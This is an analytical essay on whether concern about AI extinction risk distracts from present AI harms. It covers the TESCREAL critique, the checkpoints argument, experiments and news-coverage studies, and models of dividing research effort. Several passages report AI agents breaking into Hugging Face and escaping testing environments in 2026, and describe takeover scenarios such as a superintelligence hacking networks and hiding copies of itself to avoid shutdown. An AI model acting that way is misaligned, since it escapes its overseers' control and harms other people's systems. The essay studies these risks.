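Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the priority given to existential risk comes from a harmful worldview, which they call TESCREAL after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their paper, which DAIR summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost any intellectual task) has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the movement's discriminatory attitudes lead it to build systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" helps it evade accountability.

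Gebru and Torres described how they came to this view in a public conversation in 2023, the transcript of which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Torres had been a longtermist for many years. Gebru recalled an effective altruist telling her more than a decade earlier that, by an expected-value argument, even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence mattered more than anything else because so many people would live in the future. She found this ridiculous, but such people were then on the fringe and she could avoid them. Now, she said, they were at the forefront of funding and company-building, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

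Their strongest point is that if a few donors and executives have the power to decide what would benefit humanity, people who don't share their hopes have good reason to ask who chose them. An idea's history can be a reason to look for prejudice in it, but it can't show whether an AI system could escape human control. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* also questions whether the label explains anything.

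Gebru's objection to tiny probabilities also applies to only one version of the argument. The version that counts only living people doesn't depend on a vast future population or a wish to transcend humanity. Hinton's estimate of 20 per cent and Ord's of one in ten aren't tiny, though they may be badly wrong. Someone who rejects longtermism entirely therefore still has to explain why such estimates are too high, or why nobody can do much about the danger.

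### Checkpoints before catastrophe

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives reasons to think the estimates are too high. Three of the four writers are academics in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, but argue that a hostile AI would still have to pass several checkpoints where people could stop it.

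The main argument against putting extinction first is that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep humanity alive, much as people need plants for oxygen. It could do without people only if machines also ran the mines, factories, power stations and shipping. Creating such an economy would take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and people could reconsider at every major step. An AI could also kill large numbers of people with weapons of mass destruction, but only if it controlled some, and proponents of this argument say governments shouldn't build autonomous weapons of that kind anyway. Critics object that AI could manipulate people into helping it, and proponents reply that the best preparation is to fight existing scams and misinformation.

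They compare the case for giving AI extinction global priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. The comparison doesn't fit the version that counts eight billion people, because that number is finite and a low enough probability would defeat the argument. They also point out that society spends little on preventing asteroid strikes because they are so unlikely. Longtermists use the same example to argue the opposite. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad cites, estimated that early asteroid detection cost 14 cents for each life it saved in expectation, counting future lives. If prevention is cheap, it can be a good use of money even when the probability of disaster is low.

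In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply to the checkpoints argument. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.) They doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence existed. By definition, it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might make money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off.

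They think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint. But it would work only if people could recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New models have shown abilities that their makers didn't predict, and methods for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading explanations. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when the profits at stake were much smaller than they may become.

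The reply about later checkpoints depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined, since a system that outdoes people at almost everything can presumably get past their defences too. Richards and colleagues have a better case if AI improves gradually and people see many weaker systems misbehave first. Even then, people can intervene at a checkpoint only if they know they have reached it. That requires testing whether models can hack, deceive their overseers or copy themselves, and much of this work is research on existential risk. The checkpoints argument therefore supports monitoring the danger more than it supports ending research on it.

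Swoboda and colleagues also consider what they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor regulation. Since society should reduce these failings anyway, it has little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing such failings would prevent many serious harms. But researchers may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and nobody has shown that society lacks the resources to do both. If every disaster counts as human frailty because a person made some decision along the way, the claim becomes true by definition and is no help in deciding what to do.

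### What the 2026 incidents change

In 2023, critics could reasonably describe an AI system escaping its maker's controls as hypothetical. That has been harder to say since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Swoboda and colleagues had named hacking as one way an AI might get things people had not given it. One step in the scenario that critics called speculative has now happened, though on a small scale and with systems far short of superintelligence.

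The incident doesn't show that AI could run power stations or survive without people, so the argument about resources still stands. METR's reviewers also thought the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so their assessment offers little reassurance about next year's models.

Researchers who study loss of control can now examine real failures, much as Chowdhury's team examined cropped pictures. This narrows one of the advantages that research on present harms had. The break-in was also a present harm, and its victim was an identifiable company. Precise forecasts of extinction are still speculative, but the claim that AI agents can evade their makers' controls and attack other people's computers no longer is.

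### Hinton's remark about Gebru

On 2 May 2023, a day after news broke that he had left Google, Hinton told CNN that AI might one day take control from people. The interviewer asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers like Gebru, whose job at Google had ended in 2020 after the dispute over "Stochastic Parrots". According to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he answered that their concerns were rather different from his and that it was easier to speak out after leaving a company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

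This is defensible as a ranking, and almost a truism, since discrimination by software doesn't threaten to end the human species. But the interviewer had asked about support for colleagues who spoke out, not which danger was greater, and publicly supporting Gebru in 2020 would have taken almost nothing away from work on AI takeover. A ranking becomes a dismissal when someone uses it to justify ignoring the lesser problem even where addressing it would take nothing away from the greater one.

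Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former colleague at Google, told Fortune (2023) it was "a privilege" that Hinton could skip past the discrimination and hate speech that AI was already spreading. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had just released the statement on extinction, made a similar criticism in their Boston Globe essay. They took future risks seriously and applauded Hinton's resignation, but they wrote that "rhetoric like this should be avoided" because talk of larger risks should not divert attention from present harms. They also thought both kinds of harm came from companies that profit from releasing AI systems before making them safe and fair.

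Hinton later gave Rolling Stone a better explanation for his silence about Gebru's firing. He had never dealt with her at Google, and colleagues he trusted disagreed about the firing. In the same reply, he called bias an urgent problem, though a lesser one than AI takeover.

### From "more important" to "only"

Work on the most important problem in the world is not always the best use of the next dollar. Suppose a donor can fund projects to reduce extinction risk or a rival project that is certain to save 10,000 lives, all at the same price. The first extinction-risk project saves 80,000 lives in expectation, and each later one saves half as many as the one before because the best ideas have been used. The fourth saves 10,000, and a fifth would save 5,000. After funding four, a donor who cares only about the number of lives saved should fund the rival project next, even though extinction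 is still the larger danger.

Longtermists can answer that if 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, the fifth extinction project is still worth far more than the rival, and the extinction projects don't become worth less than it until the twenty-fifth. This answer depends on figures Thorstad disputes, and some longtermists reject it on other grounds. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even people who give overwhelming weight to the long-term future have many other options with expected value comparable to that of reducing existential risk. Bostrom himself called his advice to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb at best, since there are clearly other moral ends.

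Putting present harms first doesn't justify attending only to them either. Richards and colleagues would give existential risk a lower priority than climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, but they say that research on it should not stop. Nature's editors went further and asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. To support that request, they would need to show both that present harms matter more and that discussing extinction makes those harms worse, for example by diverting attention or money.

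## Whether concern about existential risk draws attention from present harms

*Nature*'s editors objected to talk of an AI doomsday partly because they thought it drew attention away from the harms AI was already causing. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. It is a claim about cause and effect, so someone can test it without first deciding which danger is greater. But people who make it may mean any of four things:

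- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Media coverage: stories about extinction take the place of stories about present harms.
- Policy: governments that take up extinction do less about present harms.
- Money and labour: existential risk attracts grants and researchers that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

Concern about existential risk could draw attention from present harms among some groups but not others. Voters might worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while the people best able to study it take jobs testing for loss of control. More attention to existential risk also does not prove that present harms get less. A newspaper that runs ten more stories about extinction might drop ten about facial recognition, or it might drop ten about football.

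### Where the claim came from

The 2023 version of the claim goes back to the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply to the pause letter, three days after it came out. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote in the statement, which DAIR published. The letter's favourable press coverage dismayed them, and they worried about its effect on regulation. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted gig workers, artists and immigrants to have a say. They warned that distraction was dangerous but offered no evidence that attention had already shifted.

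*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo for the concern that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention.

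Richards and colleagues were among the few to explain how concern about existential risk might draw attention from present harms. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so interest can concentrate on a single subject. Their main worry was the neglect of dangers outside AI. Finite attention makes distraction possible, but we can't tell from it which subjects will lose attention. Worry about extinction could also make people more curious about everything else AI does.

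Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into several supposed effects of talking about extinction, including more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. As such talk increased, funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could easily have caused both the investment and the worry. The researchers conclude that the claims about distraction are largely unsupported, though they admit that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may look essential to someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about an AI takeover.

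Those who doubt that concern about existential risk draws attention from present harms take much of their evidence from Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety camp. In late 2023 he noticed that both sides were asserting their views without data, so he examined new policies, Google searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to their organisations, and the parallel with environmentalism. He considered each of these weak evidence, but thought that together they gave some reason to believe that attention to extinction had not yet reduced attention to present harms.

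The comparison with environmentalism is the least helpful. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet people seldom complain that concern about climate change distracts from it. Grunewald suspected that this was because few environmentalists who care about immediate damage dismiss the more speculative kind. In AI, many people care about immediate harms and dismiss more speculative ones.

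### What people worry about after reading the headlines

The best test of the claim about public concern comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

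One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about present harms, which Hoes and Gilardi call immediate risks. A third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

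Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating (scale) | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
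|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

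The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings for present harms rose slightly or hardly moved, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the rated impact of present harms in the second experiment. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), so it deserves to be taken seriously. But the third experiment, which was larger and asked participants to rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found a small rise. Judging by the reported p-value, that result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a slightly weaker claim than their paper's title makes.

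Participants in every group of the third experiment thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. This is unsurprising, since some of the present harms had already happened.

The experiments measured reactions to five headlines in one sitting, so they can't show the effect of months of alarming news. The participants had signed up to a survey website, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender but not otherwise representative. Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because participants can give both dangers higher scores without having to choose between them.

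In a much smaller experiment from around the time of Grunewald's analysis, a student on an AI safety course surveyed 82 people, asking some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Thinking about safety first did not reduce how significant bias seemed to people, or their support for policy or research funding to address it. It increased their support for policy on bias. Starting with bias had no significant effect on views about safety. With six comparisons, however, at least one would appear significant by chance about a quarter of the time even if the order made no difference, so the result justifies little more than running a larger experiment.

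In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings make people want to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

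Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper is meant to help campaigners mobilise the public behind policies against AI risk. They regard extinction as a real danger but advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

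If campaigners take this advice, fear of extinction will lead them to talk more about present harms rather than distract from them. But they would choose the harms that persuade people. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and racial bias was not among the six themes, so researchers who study discrimination might gain little from such a campaign.

Warnings about extinction therefore probably do not reduce public concern about present harms, at least when exposure is brief. Most of the evidence comes from one pair of researchers, but their samples were large and they repeated the test.

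### News coverage and the Coxon episode

Existential risk took up only a small share of news coverage of AI's dangers in the period when people first complained that it was a distraction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms. About 7 per cent of the articles mentioned existential risks. Half mentioned social harms such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal harms and violations of rights. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent.

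When Allaham and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that the model had put about 15 per cent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. Still, errors of that size are unlikely to hide a heavy focus on extinction in the press. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly finds that journalists give more weight to tangible social harms than the research literature does. Neither finding rules out displacement, because a total for nearly three years can't show whether stories about bias became rarer in the months when stories about extinction multiplied.

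Grunewald's figures do follow changes over time, though they measure public curiosity rather than the number of stories. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected Google searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with AI ethics or other present concerns. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He estimated that this interest increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and reduced searches for copyright, each by a modest amount, about 0.3 standard deviations. It also very slightly reduced searches for "AI ethics", by his estimate, although these rose overall that year. The estimates assume that no outside event affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald himself didn't believe.

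He also found that several critics, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster once extinction was in the news. That is good evidence that the critics weren't silenced. But many of the new followers may have come for the dispute about extinction, and may not be learning about harms such as biased welfare software.

Better evidence of competition in the news comes from September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose departure from Anthropic made headlines around the world, explained on X why he had left. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). He also wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

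Coxon was making a prediction and describing his colleagues' beliefs, not revealing an incident. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead, but he expected the race to make companies cut corners as their models became harder to monitor. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it less likely that he was trying to raise its value, though he still had a stake in OpenAI.

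Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that a warning from another departing Anthropic researcher in February 2026 drew about one million. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described an esoteric debate suddenly reaching lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

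In October Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to be as important as the industrial revolution but not more so, compared this with the response to the summer's hacking incidents. They observed that when AI agents broke into real companies' systems, the news made a few headlines and got orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon did. They think this is because extinction is visceral, while hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people. Narayanan and Kapoor take catastrophe seriously, and think governments spend far too little on preparing for pandemics and large cyberattacks. But they complain that the media reward a speculative warning over dangers with better evidence.

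They seem right about what attracts attention, although they didn't count stories, and a view on X may last only a second. But unequal coverage doesn't by itself show that one subject drew attention from the other. The incidents came to light weeks before Coxon's post, so the post can't explain why they had made so little impression by then. The post probably revived interest in them. Huamani's report on the resignation, which the Associated Press distributed, retells how both companies' models had broken out of their testing environments, and Coxon pointed to such incidents as signs of the danger.

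Nobody seems to have measured whether coverage of other present harms fell after 8 September. The dispute over data centres was already a prominent story by then. Lichtenberg cites a recent poll in which 64 per cent of respondents opposed building them rapidly and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. He suggests that this anger had prepared people to believe the worst about AI companies, which would explain why Coxon succeeded where earlier warnings had faded. If so, anger over a present harm helped to spread a warning about extinction. Lichtenberg also mentions availability cascades, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right.

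Opinion polls suggest that concern about existential risk has grown, but they do not show what it has displaced. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of American liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor note that in Gallup's polls only about half a per cent of people name AI or technology as the most important issue. With so little public attention on AI, growing concern about extinction could easily draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI.

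Stories about extinction can clearly dominate news about AI for a while, but the claim that they reduce coverage of present harms remains unproven. Showing this would require weekly counts of both kinds of story before and after an event like Coxon's resignation.

### Laws and official priorities

A headline experiment is weak evidence about legislation. A survey respondent can rate extinction and bias nine out of ten each, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between the two. Its members might leave a briefing on extinction more worried about bias and still hold fewer hearings on it. A few ministers and officials also make most of these decisions, and they listen more to lobbyists and advisers than to the average reader of headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting that Hoes and Gilardi's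 result is evidence against distraction in individuals but not that it settles what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

Concern about existential risk did not appear to draw early policy attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

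Grunewald did count the British government's AI summit of November 2023 as some evidence that concern about existential risk draws attention from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers had said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That is a fair reason for one summit to leave those subjects out, if the other bodies do deal with them.

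Most of this evidence is out of date, since the administration that succeeded Biden's turned away from research on fairness and misinformation. Fear of extinction doesn't explain that change well, because officials also dropped the word "safety". Senator Ted Cruz called the risk of extinction "scary as hell" after Coxon's post, but he had compiled his list of questionable science grants well over a year earlier. His objections to those grants seem to have been unrelated to AI takeover.

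Two other cases fit the distraction hypothesis better. Britain dropped bias from its AI institute's mandate but kept loss of control, and the *International AI Safety Report* no longer has a separate section on bias. In both cases, limited staff or space forced a choice, and research on bias received less attention. But the British institute's mandate also included fraud, a present harm, so ministers were giving priority to security, not only to preventing extinction.

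Narayanan used to make the distraction argument and has since said publicly that he was wrong. He distinguishes distraction's effect on individuals' opinions from its effect on the coalitions that lobby governments, and he thinks events have borne out neither. He also thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind carries some weight because he still criticizes predictions of extinction.

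Events in the autumn of 2026 may test whether concern about existential risk draws attention from present harms. Senator Bernie Sanders said after Coxon's post that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A pause would not help someone whom existing software has already misidentified. But alarm about extinction may create support for regulation of every kind. In an Opinium poll that month, 69 per cent of British adults wanted more regulation of AI, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, though the question didn't specify which dangers the rules should address.

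The hypothesis therefore has little support as a general claim about policy. It is more plausible for particular institutions with a narrow mandate, but even there, nobody has shown that bias would have stayed on the agenda if ministers had never heard of existential risk.

### Grants and careers

Grunewald found no sign in 2023 that concern about existential risk was drawing money away from work on present harms. That August, after a spring of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. In November, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, but they set no deadline. Because foundations can take months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities, Grunewald could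 rule out only a sudden collapse in funding for this work.

Funding for existential risk has grown enormously since then, and Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 alone came to about twice what the ten foundations had promised together. This doesn't show that money was diverted from present harms, because Coefficient Giving's main donors were never an important source of funding for research on discrimination. If they had given less to AI safety, they might have spent more on mosquito nets. It would be much better evidence if Ford or another established funder of AI ethics moved its grants to existential risk. Without a count of spending on present harms since 2023, it isn't clear whether that field has grown or shrunk.

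Researchers are scarcer than funding, and a graduate who spends a year in a safety programme can't spend that year auditing welfare software. Applications to MATS have risen, and mechanistic interpretability has attracted academics who study language processing. These shifts towards safety research are probably the best evidence for any part of the distraction hypothesis. However, we don't know what the newcomers would have done otherwise. Some might have studied bias, while others would have built products at a technology company. MATS could learn a good deal about this by asking its applicants for their second choice.

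Grunewald came to think the argument about distraction mattered less than it seemed, because it rests on a disagreement about how large the risks are. If AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, a student who leaves bias research to work on preventing that may be making a good choice, even though bias research is worse off. If the chance is negligible, she is wasting her talent. People who call her move a distraction are assuming the risk is that small.

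## The argument for letting researchers choose, and its limits

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so nobody can say for certain whether a student who leaves bias research to work on preventing one has chosen well. The student, a funder, an employer or a ministry still has to make that choice. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case for leaving it to researchers, and his argument doesn't depend on the size of any particular risk.

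### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argues that a group of helpers would finish a giant jigsaw puzzle fastest by working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, everyone else looks for the next step it makes possible. Dividing the pieces equally among them would fail, because few of the pieces in any one share would fit together. Putting one person in charge would also fail, because the group could then achieve no more than that person could.

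In Polanyi's view, scientists read what others have published and choose problems that suit their own abilities. No scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science, so a central planner would have to decide without most of the relevant knowledge. The uses of research are also hard to foresee. In January 1945 someone on a BBC programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

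If Polanyi is right, a ministry or foundation that allowed research on only one AI risk would often be guessing which projects were relevant to it. An experiment on how a model exploits a badly chosen goal might help correct a hospital's triage software or control a far more capable system, and the experimenter may not know which.

But the argument fits research on AI risk imperfectly. Polanyi was defending research whose purpose is knowledge, and he excluded work in industrial and government laboratories from his argument. He called the aim of steering science towards public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical", but the reason to study AI risk is to prevent harm. His main evidence against planning is one poor attempt at it, which doesn't show that every attempt will fail. In 1945 the Royal Society asked its committees to list neglected subjects. Polanyi found his own committee's list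 vague and trivial, and the universities seem to have ignored the whole exercise.

The argument also depends on researchers being able to see each other's results. When AI companies withhold papers or redact outside reviewers' findings, researchers choose their next step without knowing what others have already learned.

### Kitcher's chemists

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a different reason for wanting researchers to spread out. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They all agree that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use it. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the community would have done better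 if some had tried the less promising method.

Kitcher also works out how many should have done so. Suppose that a method's chance of success with *n* people is *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kn*</sup>), where *p* is the highest chance it could reach with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If there are *N* chemists and at most one method can succeed, the best number to put on the first method is

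*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − ln *p*<sub>2</sub>) / 2*k*

The community should therefore split between the methods when it has many members, when both methods' chances of success rise quickly as people join, or when the methods have similar prospects. With 20 chemists, ceilings of 60 and 30 per cent, and *k* = 0.2, the chance of success is 59 per cent if everyone uses the better method and 78.5 per cent if 12 use it and 8 use the other.

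Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s there seemed to be rigorous proof that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

This is an argument for variety, which someone with perfect judgement could produce by giving orders. Ambition can produce much of the same variety when researchers choose freely. Kitcher supposes that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, and some chemists leave it for the other. With the numbers above, 15 chemists end up on one method and 5 on the other, which gives a 76 per cent chance of success without anyone planning it.

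Kitcher's chemists all want the same thing, but existential risk and present harms are separate problems, and solving one doesn't remove the need to solve the other. This strengthens the case for dividing the work, since success on either problem is valuable in itself, but someone has to judge how much each is worth. He only briefly mentions how people might be divided between fields, noting that the difficulty of retraining may make this harder.

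### A hundred researchers and two problems

An invented example shows what the judgement depends on. Suppose that 100 researchers can each work on one of two problems. The value of the work is 10 times the square root of the number of people on the first problem, and 6 times the square root of the number on the second. Returns therefore diminish, as each extra person adds less than the one before. The last column of the table shows the results if returns don't diminish and each researcher adds 1 on the first problem or 0.6 on the second.

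| Researchers on first and second problem | Value with diminishing returns | Value with proportional returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 74 and 26 | 117 | 90 |
| 50 and 50 | 113 | 80 |
| 0 and 100 | 60 | 60 |

If returns diminish, the best split is about 74 to 26, and even an equal split beats putting everyone on the more valuable problem. The hundredth person on that problem adds only about 0.5, while the first person on the other adds 6. If returns are proportional, everyone should work on the more valuable problem, because moving anyone off it reduces the total value.

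A whole field should therefore study a single risk only if the last researcher on that risk would achieve more than the first researcher on the other. That could happen if the problem is so large that returns have hardly begun to diminish, or if a field needs a critical mass of people before it makes much progress. In one such case, Kitcher finds that a community too small to exhaust even one method should put everyone on the better one. This argument for concentrating on existential risk was more reasonable when only a few dozen people studied it than it is today.

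An enormous difference in value would have the same effect. If the first problem were worth ten times as much as the second, the best split would still assign one researcher in a hundred to the second. But someone who accepts the longtermist expected-value argument would assign nobody to it.

The example also treats researchers as interchangeable. An expert on discrimination law might contribute little to the study of loss of control, so moving her there could lose a good deal for almost no gain. The example also assumes that we know which problem matters more. If there is an even chance that the 10 and the 6 should be swapped, putting everyone on the first problem is worth 80 on average, while an equal split is worth 113 either way.

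A single organisation can still reasonably study only one risk. If 90 other researchers are already split 64 to 26 between two problems, a new group of ten should put all its people on the first. It would go wrong only if it told the 26 working on the second to switch.

### Why free choice can miss the best split

Researchers left to themselves don't necessarily divide 74 to 26. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, a chapter by philosophers of science, observes that scientists consider grants, prizes and prestige as well as what they learn from one another. It finds that the resulting unplanned coordination seems to help scientific communities. Whether it helps in a particular case depends on how well the rewards match the value of the work.

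Suppose the people working on each problem share its value equally, as Kitcher's chemists share the chance of a prize. Researchers who each want the largest share then happen to settle at the best split. If a wealthy donor doubles the reward for the first problem, the split becomes about 92 to 8 and the total value falls from 117 to 113.

But the donor may be correcting an earlier distortion. If ridicule had halved the reward for working on the first problem, only about 41 people would have chosen it, and the total would have been 110. Doubling the reward would then restore the best split. Donors who fund research on existential risk could describe their early grants in roughly this way. Their critics could answer that the extra money remains even though the ridicule has faded. The two sides would then disagree about what researchers would choose without either influence, which is hard to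 observe.

Researchers also follow each other. In Kitcher's model, when a method works only if enough people use it, the first person to switch to it gains nothing, so a large community can stay concentrated on one method even though everyone would benefit if several people switched. His remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole team at once. A funder that supports several groups at once can do the same, as Google did for cold fusion. A little central direction can therefore increase the variety of research, which Polanyi's argument doesn't allow for.

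### Being free to study a risk and being paid to

Polanyi strongly defended scientific freedom, but he didn't think any scientist had a right to a grant. He wanted funders to move money from subjects that yielded little of scientific merit to the most promising people and subjects. He didn't mind whether the money was public or private, as long as funders followed scientific opinion.

Polanyi also didn't think anyone had a right to a respectful hearing. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the work but didn't believe it, and none thought it worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring it. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time, but wrote that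 "these risks have to be taken" to keep out cranks.

His kind of freedom protects researchers from ministers and planners, but not from their colleagues. It would have done little to help David Krueger in 2013, when other students mocked his fears about AI. Freedom to choose a subject is worth much more if it includes protection from punishment by other researchers, and such protection doesn't require anyone to fund or admire the work.

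Refusing to fund a researcher leaves her where she was, while punishing her takes away something she would have had for equally good work on another subject. A foundation devoted to existential risk can turn down a team that studies hiring software without punishing it, but a university punishes a good computer scientist if it denies her promotion because she signed a statement about extinction. Cancelling a grant halfway through because of its topic is closer to a punishment than refusing it at the start, since the researcher may already have hired staff and turned down other work.

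The distinction is less clear when there is only one funder, and the best remedy is usually more funders with different views. A right to be funded would require someone to decide which of the many applicants held it, and that person would have the power Polanyi wanted to keep from planners.

Polanyi's method of awarding grants also needs judges who understand the subjects they compare. He thought scientists could collectively rank work as different as astronomy and medicine, because those in neighbouring fields can assess one another's work and chains of such neighbours link every field. If few people can judge both an audit of welfare software and a test for deceptive models, a funder dividing money between them has no shared opinion to follow.

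### When a finding is too dangerous to publish

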